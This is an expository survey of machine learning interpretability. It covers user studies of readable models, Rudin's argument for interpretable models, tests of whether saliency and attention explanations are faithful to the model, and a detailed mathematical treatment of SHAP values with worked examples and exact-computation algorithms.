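In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants to test what people do with a model they can read. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had a linear model and differed only in whether it used two features or eight and whether participants saw its coefficients. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot,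 then subtracted $260,000. For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups did. They did not follow its predictions more closely than other people followed those of the eight-feature black box, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better by simply accepting them.

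The last apartment was chosen because the model overpriced it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two-feature model valued it at about $1.5 million because it added the full $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than participants who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

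The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices themselves before seeing any model, and those with visible coefficients were no worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, about half of 800 participants saw a message that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who did not when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

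Too much detail also seemed to hurt, since people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions in the first two experiments. One of those coefficients may have looked like an error because it subtracted money for each additional room. It did so because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately.

These participants were lay people working with one type of model, so the results may not apply to experts. The researchers used the coefficients to see how much the model would add for an extra bathroom, and they based the trap on that amount. Readable models may therefore help a person who is looking for errors more than one who is making a decision.

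### Rudin's case and the reply from accuracy

Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, instead of trying to explain black boxes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) supports this by pointing out that researchers developed machine learning largely for low-stakes tasks, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single mistake matters little.

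Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race and that COMPAS seems to be non-linear. The linear model could therefore have given weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. Complexity also makes errors in the data more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

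The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so, particularly for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. She cites CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules, which predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

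That comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if it were public. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then to explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes did no better on these data than interpretable models, and her team won a prize with an interpretable model.

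She offers a general reason to expect such results. With limited data, many different models may predict about equally well. The larger this group, the more likely it is to include a simple model. The argument is plausible, but it does not guarantee a simple model for any particular problem, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

More recent evidence on tabular data is mixed. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven types of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An additive model sums a separate curve for each feature, so a person can read it as a set of charts. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer pretrained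 on millions of artificial tables, which outperformed the previous leading methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. An interpretable model that matched the best black-box model a few years ago may no longer do so.

Rejecting a more accurate black box means accepting more errors. Lipton warns that building transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care. Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator could then judge the trade-off for each system, and a bank could no longer claim without evidence that it needs a neural network.

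Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, as she partly acknowledges, because deep learning has brought major gains there and a model that uses only a handful of pixels makes no sense. Her group addresses this with a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of training images, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. A person can read the final sum, but the similarities depend on activations from an ordinary deep network, so it may remain unclear why the network rates two throats as similar.

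For text, the loss in performance is clearer. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could trace how these models performed several simple tasks, but making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability, and keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult. The language models people use every day are far larger, so explaining their predictions still requires post-hoc methods.

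## How an explanation is checked against the model

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore separate faithfulness to the model from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers had often confused the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with reasons attached. If the reasons are plausible but unfaithful, she may base a legal decision on reasoning the model never used.

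A second model trained on explanations written by people can produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. It learns to give the kind of reason a person would give, but nothing guarantees that this reason matches the first model's computation. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a network estimates bone age from X-rays of children's hands but relies on a hospital's tag in the image, a heat map that highlights the tag is faithful, although a radiologist would find the tag absurd as a reason. Developers need to see this explanation because it reveals a flaw in the network.

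### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by eye

Because the network's true reasons are normally unknown, an explanation cannot be checked against them directly. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations, and comparisons with words that people have marked as important, measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how a viewer who sees a heat map highlight an object in an image may wrongly conclude that the network used that object.

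Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. The experiments with doctors and factory workers described earlier therefore measure how useful explanations are, not how faithful they are.

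Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They predict what should happen if the explanation is right, then change the input, the weights or the training data to see whether it does.

### Removing or keeping the highlighted inputs

A deletion test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. A sufficiency test keeps only those inputs and measures how close the output is to the original.

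The model that misclassified "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" gave the label "positive" a probability of 0.82. Suppose an explanation highlights "handsome", and deleting this word lowers the probability to 0.35. The drop of 0.47 in this deletion test suggests that the prediction depended on the word. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 when "handsome" is the only input, the word is also nearly sufficient for the prediction.

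The two tests can disagree when one part of the input can substitute for another. For example, a model might label a review negative if it contains either "dull" or "boring", and an explanation of its prediction for "a dull, boring film" might highlight only "dull". This explanation passes the sufficiency test because "dull" alone produces the same prediction, but it fails the deletion test because the model still labels "a boring film" negative. Tests of this kind assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption but do not endorse it, and it often fails for neural networks.

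Even when an explanation clearly passes the check, the result is evidence only about the model's inputs and outputs. It can show that a prediction depended on certain words, but not how the network combined them.

### Scrambling the network

A randomisation test can show that an explanation has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heat maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned.

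One of the networks tested was Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, which was scrambled in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find important regions. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

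Some methods fell in between, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. After several steps of scrambling, a person could still make out the bird in its map, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive no longer matched the original. The bird remained visible because the pixel values are part of the product. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, every background pixel has the value zero, so the map shows the shape of the digit whatever the weights are.

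In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on the mislabelled images. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising the wrong labels, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for finding errors in a model, but a method that passes may be unsuitable too. Even a program that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change with the weights. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this modified test. Researchers still use the original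 version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image model and found that they changed considerably.

### Planting a false cue

Planted-shortcut tests come closest to providing a correct answer to check an explanation against, because researchers train the model on a false cue and so know what the explanation should find. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They used stripes and a blurred background as cues in other models.

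To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups. If more than 85% of these X-rays moved into the pre-puberty group, they counted the model as dependent on the tag. They also trained normal models, for which adding any of the cues moved fewer than 10% of the X-rays.

They then compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a standard measure of visual similarity. Unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For the models that relied on the tag, the average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, so the maps did highlight it. For normal models shown the same tagged X-rays, the scores were still between 0.46 and 0.61, so the maps partly highlighted the tag even though those models did not use it.

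Guided backpropagation scored highest both for models that used the tag and for models that did not. One would expect this from a method that tends to outline whatever is visible, and it shows why a test needs models both with and without the shortcut.

In practice, a developer usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. An X-ray without the tag can't reveal it because there is no tag to highlight. The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants were warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only for people who were warned and saw scores for how strongly the classifier relied on named concepts, including the shortcut.

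Other researchers have reached more hopeful conclusions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure and argued that some explanations may detect shortcuts nobody knows about in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) examined text classifiers with planted words and found that versions of a method researchers had dismissed as inferior could be better at finding the shortcut.

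A model may also use the planted cue alongside genuine evidence, in which case a map that highlights only the cue is incomplete. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou et al., 2021) addresses this by reassigning the labels at random before adding the cue. The original image then predicts the label no better than chance, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from the cue. This makes it clearer what a correct map should highlight, but the model is less like one that anybody would use. The heat maps in both of Adebayo's studies came from gradient-based methods, so neither this kind of test nor the 2018 experiments establish how faithful SHAP values or attention weights are.

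### Why damaged inputs can mislead

Deletion and sufficiency tests work on an ordinary trained model, so they are easier to apply to language models in use. But they create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "unfulfilling" from the film review leaves "handsome but suspense drama", which no one would write. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of important information or just the broken English.

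Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the method of removing tokens matters. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. In each text they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and removed the rest, either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, and 50% is no better than chance.

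They illustrate the calculation with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty input scores 0.50. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone score 0.72. The share of the prediction that survives is therefore

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

This beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. With the same explanation and model but other words filling the gaps, the score is 0.61, the surviving share is 0.39 and the win rate is 68%.

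The differences were sometimes much larger in the actual experiments. The table gives win rates for attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads. In e-SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. IMDB contains long film reviews, and AG News contains news items to sort by topic.

| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
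|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Attention looks like a very good explanation of Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI when words are deleted, but worse than a random choice of words when they are replaced. Neither figure is the true one, because deletion leaves an unnatural fragment and replacement can introduce words that carry evidence of their own. On long reviews the effect was reversed for most models, probably because deleting 80% of a long text damages it so much. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deletion and replacement moved attention across the 55% threshold that the researchers required as positive evidence. The result for Qwen on e-SNLI is more trustworthy because it holds under both tests.

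Comparing an explanation with random words matters as much as the choice of replacement. Removing almost any words from a text changes the output, so a large change alone proves little. With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random words, and most of these used gradients. In four short film reviews examined closely, the gradient method picked out words such as "a" but not the adjectives, and its win rate was 0% under both tests.

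Another way to handle unnatural inputs, used by the 2025 method F-Fidelity, is to train the model further on damaged texts so that they no longer fall outside its training data. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a modified model, while an auditor needs to know about the one in use.

The amount of text that remains can also distort the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a softer test that blanks out words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text and preserves more of the prediction. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept about 17, and the random scores did better on sufficiency, by 0.132 to 0.052.

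Huang and Chan corrected this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

average of (score^α) = π

Here π is the share of words that every method must keep on average. Squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, preserves their order but lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.36. With π the same for every method, attention beat random scores on sufficiency for the same Llama model, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 over five datasets. It did slightly worse than random scores in the matching deletion test, at 0.768 against 0.779, but would have done better without one dataset of yes-or-no questions.

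Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the words badly or the model needed more context to do the task. They also acknowledge that text with blanked-out words may still differ from natural text, so their correction makes the comparison between methods fairer but does not solve the problem of unnatural inputs.

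### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg expected results like these. Like Rudin, they hold that any explanation that only approximates the model must be wrong somewhere, so users learn very little from proof that a method is not perfectly faithful. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs.

The ICE results support that proposal and suggest that even a single model and task may be too broad a scope. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate was 72.7% with one wording of the instructions and 43.4% with another. A developer who wants to rely on an explanation method should therefore test it on her own model with her own instructions. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two ways of removing words, always with a random comparison, and treating any gap between the results as real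 uncertainty. Barez and colleagues report wider calls for claims about how networks work internally to be falsifiable and reproducible, and others can at least check a win rate published with its random comparison.

Judging an explanation by its plausibility cannot replace such a test. In the e-SNLI dataset, people had marked the words that justified each answer. Basu and Chakraborty measured how far an explanation's words overlapped with the marked words, and whether this overlap correlated with the explanation's win rate. In three models, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. Their samples of roughly 350 to 490 texts were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but large enough to detect a strong one.

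Training can make attention both more faithful to the model and closer to the reasons people give. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, studied a network that judged how one person or group in a sentence felt about another. They masked one word at a time to find the word that most affected the prediction, then checked where that word ranked by attention weight. In one task, ordinary attention did not focus on the words that mattered. When they trained the attention weights to match words that people had marked as reasons, attention became more faithful and the network's performance rose by 4 to 8 points. This training changes the network as well as the explanation, so it cannot be used to explain a model that must stay as it is.

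## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

SHAP divides a prediction using a rule from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should share a payoff they have earned together. The question is harder to answer when a player's contribution depends on who else takes part, for example because two players do the same job. In SHAP, the players are the features of one input and the payoff is the model's prediction.

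In a lecture, Lee (2022), one of the two researchers who introduced SHAP, lists four conditions that only Shapley's solution satisfies. The shares must add up to what the whole group earns, minus what would be earned with no players. Interchangeable players must get equal shares. A player who never adds anything must get nothing. If the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game must be the sums of their shares in each. Because of this last condition, if a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values.

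### Shapley's formula

To apply Shapley's solution, one needs to know what every possible group of players would earn. The value function v gives this number. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S count as known. If there are n features, the share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i becomes known after the features in S. The first bracket is the weight of that change in the average.

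The weights come from imagining that the features become known one at a time, in a random order. There are n! possible orders. The features in S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining features can be arranged in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after it. The weight is therefore the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and φ_i is the average contribution of feature i over all orders.

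Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with a sickness score. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, there are two orders. If the fever becomes known first, it raises the score from 0 to 5. If it becomes known second, it lowers the score from 5 to 2. Its SHAP value is

½ × 5 + ½ × (2 − 5) = 1

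The cough also gets 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

### How to remove a feature

The sickness score has a defined value for every combination of symptoms, but a neural network can't run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee therefore define v(S) as the average prediction given the known features. They simplify this average in two steps. The first assumes that the features are independent, so a program can keep the known values, fill in the others from examples in the data, and average the resulting predictions. This can go wrong when features are correlated. The second also assumes that the model is roughly linear, so the program can fill in each unknown feature's average value and run the model only once.

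Words and image regions need their own substitutes, and Lundberg and Lee describe the ones that LIME uses. For a model that works from word counts, LIME sets the count of a removed word to zero. For a photograph, it divides the image into regions and replaces a removed region with the average of the neighbouring pixels.

In the toy lending network, the refused applicant has income 4 and debt 3, and she scores −5. SHAP compares her with an approved applicant who has income 10 and debt 4. Whenever SHAP treats one of her features as unknown, it uses the approved applicant's value instead.

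| Known features | Income used | Debt used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Income | 4 | 4 | −8 |
| Debt | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | −5 |

Her income lowers the score by 10 if it becomes known first and by 13 if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is the average, −11.5. Her debt, which is smaller than his, raises the score by 6 if it becomes known first and by 3 if second, so its SHAP value is 4.5. The two values add up to −7, which is her score minus his.

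In their earlier workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) introduced a chart for such results. It starts at the base value, here 2, and ends at the prediction, with red bars for inputs that raise the output and blue bars for inputs that lower it. They also stacked the charts for many people side by side. For a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, the stacked charts showed that marital status was the most powerful predictor. They took this as a sign that many people had reported their household's joint income.

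### What the uniqueness theorem proves

A SHAP explanation is a sum, with one base value and one number for each feature. Lundberg and Lee wanted such a sum to have three properties:

- Local accuracy means that the base value and the features' numbers add up to the model's actual prediction.
- Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero, as with a word that a review does not contain.
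- Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, that feature's number does not fall.

To illustrate consistency with the sickness score, suppose a new version gives patients with both symptoms a score of 4 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The fever still adds 5 when it comes first but now subtracts only 1 when it comes second. Its SHAP value therefore rises from 1 to 2, as consistency allows.

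Lundberg and Lee's 2017 theorem is not quite right in stating that, for a given way of removing features, Shapley values are the only numbers with all three properties. It omits symmetry, the condition that interchangeable features get equal numbers. Their 2016 paper had required symmetry, but they dropped it in 2017 because they believed that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) disproves this with a counterexample.

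If a rule always reveals the fever first, the fever gets 5 and the cough gets −3. These numbers add up to 2 and satisfy missingness and consistency, but they treat two interchangeable symptoms very differently. A clinic that always takes a patient's temperature first might have a reason to prefer these numbers. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* points out that the theorem fails if outside knowledge, such as the usual order of measurement, may influence the explanation.

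Adding symmetry back repairs the theorem without changing the SHAP values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still repeats the three-property version, but it also points out a more important limit, that the theorem assumes a fixed value function and leaves open which one to use.

If the bank compared the refused applicant with the one who has income 4 and debt 1, SHAP would attribute the whole difference to her debt. That division satisfies every condition as well as −11.5 and 4.5 do. The theorem proves that each value function has one correct division, but it doesn't determine which applicant the bank should compare her with.

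Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does, using online workers and two models simple enough to explain in a few words. In one study, 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read about three men who earned $5 because the best of them had answered five questions correctly. The second man had answered four and the third none. SHAP gives the men $3, $2 and $0. The second man gets $2 because he adds $4 in the half of the orders where he comes before the first man, and nothing in the other half.

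In both studies, the most common human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the competing methods. The participants knew exactly how each model worked, so this was a fairer test than asking people to rate an explanation of a network they couldn't understand. But the studies tested whether Shapley's idea of a fair share matches most people's, using models with two or three inputs, so they are not evidence that readers of a SHAP chart will understand a large network correctly.

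### SHAP values for a linear model

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to a single multiplication. The model is

f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n

When feature i is unknown, its term is on average w_i times the mean of x_i. When it becomes known, the term becomes w_i x_i. The change is the same whichever other features are already known, so averaging over the orders makes no difference and

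φ_i = w_i (x_i − mean of x_i)

With no features known, every feature takes its mean, so the base value is b plus the sum of each weight times its feature's mean. This is the model's average prediction.

In the loan equation, the score was 2 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and one missed payment. The base value is then 2 + 2.5 − 0.8 = 3.7. The applicant with an income of 40 and three missed payments gets 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5 for her income and −0.8 × (3 − 1) = −1.6 for her missed payments. Adding these to the base value gives 3.7 − 0.5 − 1.6 = 1.6, which is her actual score.

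Lundberg and Lee's paper gives b as the base value. This is correct if the features are centred (each has a mean of zero), but not in general. In the loan example, using b would give 2 − 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, which breaks local accuracy. A proof in *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing term.

### Estimating SHAP values for larger models

Networks have no such shortcut, and n features form 2^n sets. The five words of "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" form 32 sets, which a computer can handle easily. Twenty features form about a million, so a program that fills in the unknown features from 100 examples has to run the network about 100 million times to explain one prediction.

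Sampling is one way to reduce the work. For each feature, a program draws some random orders of the features, measures how much the output changes when that feature becomes known in each order, and averages the changes. More orders give a better estimate.

Lundberg and Lee's own general method, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the values together by fitting a linear function:

1. The program chooses a sample of feature sets, or all of them if there are few.
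2. It removes the features outside each set and runs the model on the result.
3. It gives a set of s features out of n the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of different sets of that size.
4. It finds the base value and feature numbers whose sums come closest to the model's outputs, measured by the weighted squared errors. The feature numbers are the estimated SHAP values.

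With four features, each set of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and each set of two has 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted function must match the model exactly at both. In practice, the program imposes these two requirements before it fits the rest.

The sickness score is small enough to check by hand. The base value must be 0, and the two symptoms must add up to 2. Each single-symptom set has a weight of ½, so the program minimises

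½ × (5 − φ_fever)² + ½ × (5 − φ_cough)²

If the two numbers must add up to 2, the minimum is at 1 and 1, the same answer as before. The fitted function is exact for a patient with both symptoms or neither. For a patient with only a fever, it gives 1, but the true score is 5.

Unlike LIME, which favours copies close to the original input, Kernel SHAP gives a copy with almost every feature removed as much weight as one with almost none removed. The choice of weights can change the explanation considerably. In the 2016 paper, using LIME's weights reversed the direction of some effects in explanations of a decision tree with ten features. Kernel SHAP was also more accurate than sampling feature orders for the same number of model runs, both on that kind of tree and on one that used only 3 of 100 features.

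Deep SHAP is faster because it uses the structure of the network. It adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares every activation with its value for a reference input. It runs the network on the input and on the reference, then works backwards from the output. For each small component, it divides the component's SHAP value by the change in the component's input to get a multiplier. It multiplies these along each path from the output to a feature and adds up the products. The feature's SHAP value is approximately this total times the difference between the feature and its reference value.

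In the lending network, the first unit's sum (income minus twice the debt) is 2 for the approved applicant and −2 for the refused one. Its output falls from 2 to 0 because the unit replaces negative sums with zero. A change of −4 has therefore produced a change of −2, and the multiplier is 0.5. The second unit's sum and output both rise from 2 to 5, so its multiplier is 1. The final layer multiplies the first unit's output by 2 and the second's by −1. Working back to the features gives

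income: 2 × 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 2

debt: 2 × 0.5 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 × 3 = −5

Her income is 6 lower than his and her debt is 1 lower, so Deep SHAP gives −12 for income and 5 for debt. The exact values are −11.5 and 4.5. Both pairs add up to −7, so a correct total doesn't show that the division is correct. Deep SHAP gets the division wrong because it replaces each unit's bend with a straight line between the two applicants, whereas the exact method also runs the network on the two mixed cases.

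Lundberg and Lee tested their approach on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used each method's attributions to choose 20% of the pixels to remove, aiming to turn an 8 into a 3, and measured how far the network's scores shifted. Over 20 images, methods that estimate SHAP values more closely did better. This deletion test is evidence of faithfulness, subject to the usual doubt about damaged inputs.

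### Exact values for neural networks

Estimates are hard to avoid. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) note in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact SHAP values are intractable even for a single neuron with binary inputs if it applies a sigmoid (S-shaped) function to its weighted sum. Without the sigmoid, the neuron would be a linear model and each value would take one multiplication.

Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, even with one hidden layer. If the number of neurons per layer stays fixed, however, the time needed grows only polynomially, regardless of the number of layers. This is a theoretical result about an unusual type of network, but it suggests that width affects the difficulty of computing exact values more than depth does.

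Boetius and colleagues developed an algorithm for ordinary networks that avoids checking every feature set separately. It starts with all the sets in one group and calculates a lower and an upper limit on how much a feature could contribute to any set in the group. These give limits on the SHAP value. The algorithm then splits the group into sets that contain some other feature and sets that don't, and calculates narrower limits for each half. It keeps splitting the groups that leave the most uncertainty. If the lower and upper limits meet, the value is exact. If the user stops early, the true value still lies between them.

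The tests used small networks trained on tabular data, with 100 examples to fill in unknown features. The table gives the median time to explain one prediction. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the range differs from the true value by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the program ran out of memory or took more than 600 seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Neurons in hidden layers | Checking every set | New method, exact | New method, within 10% |
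|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 25 s | 17 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 133 s | 127 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 316 s | 81 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | – | 49 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | – | 13 s |

The algorithm can therefore handle credit models with about 20 features, at least if the network is small. The result for 60 features is of limited use because an uncertainty of 10% could hide which ones mattered. If all 60 shared an output equally, each would account for less than 2% of it. In a separate test on one sonar example, the algorithm reduced the uncertainty to 1.13% within 400 seconds. It failed to find even the looser limits for three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features.

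Boetius and colleagues trained networks on the mushroom data with between 1 and 32,768 neurons in a single hidden layer, and the time needed to compute exact values grew only in proportion to the number of weights. Most of these networks were equally accurate, so they had probably learned similar functions. The algorithm also took 34 seconds to find exact values for 64 regions of a handwritten digit, using a convolutional network and setting removed regions to zero. The 64 regions can form more than 10^19 different sets, but the output was the same for many of them, so the algorithm could process them in large groups.

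Exact values can also be used to check the estimates. A newer regression method, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than Kernel SHAP on these networks. A single run of either is much faster than the exact algorithm but gives no indication of its error. Repeating the run shows how much the values vary, but loses much of the speed advantage. On the mushroom network, 100 repetitions of Kernel SHAP with the largest sample that fitted in memory took 346 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the exact values.

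## What a SHAP value does and does not say

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over a baseline. The share depends on both the baseline and the value function. Even an exact SHAP value does not establish that removing a feature with a positive value would lower the output, or that the model uses every feature with a non-zero value, and it does not reliably predict the effect of a small change. People often make these three assumptions, which all fail on models small enough to check by hand.

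### The choice of baseline

In the toy lending network, the refused applicant's SHAP values are −11.5 for income and 4.5 for debt when she is compared with one approved applicant, and 0 for income and −9 for debt when she is compared with another. Her debt counts in her favour in the first comparison and against her in the second, because she owes less than the first approved applicant and more than the second.

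A bank can use many people as the baseline instead of one. With both approved applicants as the baseline, her values are −5.75 for income and −2.25 for debt. They add up to −8, the difference between her score of −5 and the approved applicants' average of 3. The debt value of −2.25 is the average of the effects of her debt in the two separate comparisons, 4.5 and −9. With a larger baseline, a value near zero may likewise be the average of large effects in opposite directions.

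For images, the baseline is often a black picture. Under the missingness condition as stated in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. A network that distinguishes a handwritten 3 from an 8 may depend on the gaps on the left side of the 3. If the digit is white on black, the pixels in those gaps match the baseline, so they get zero however much the network depends on them.

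### Removing a feature

In the sickness score, fever and cough each have a SHAP value of 1 for a patient with both. If the fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5, even though the fever's SHAP value is positive. That value averages the 5 points that fever adds without a cough and the 3 points that it subtracts with one, and only the subtraction applies to this patient.

With n features, each feature comes last in 1/n of the orders. In a model with 20 features, the effect of removing one feature and keeping the rest therefore gets 5% of the weight in that feature's SHAP value. The other 95% goes to cases in which at least one other feature is also unknown. This complicates the deletion tests described earlier, because an exact SHAP value and a correctly measured effect of deletion can have opposite signs.

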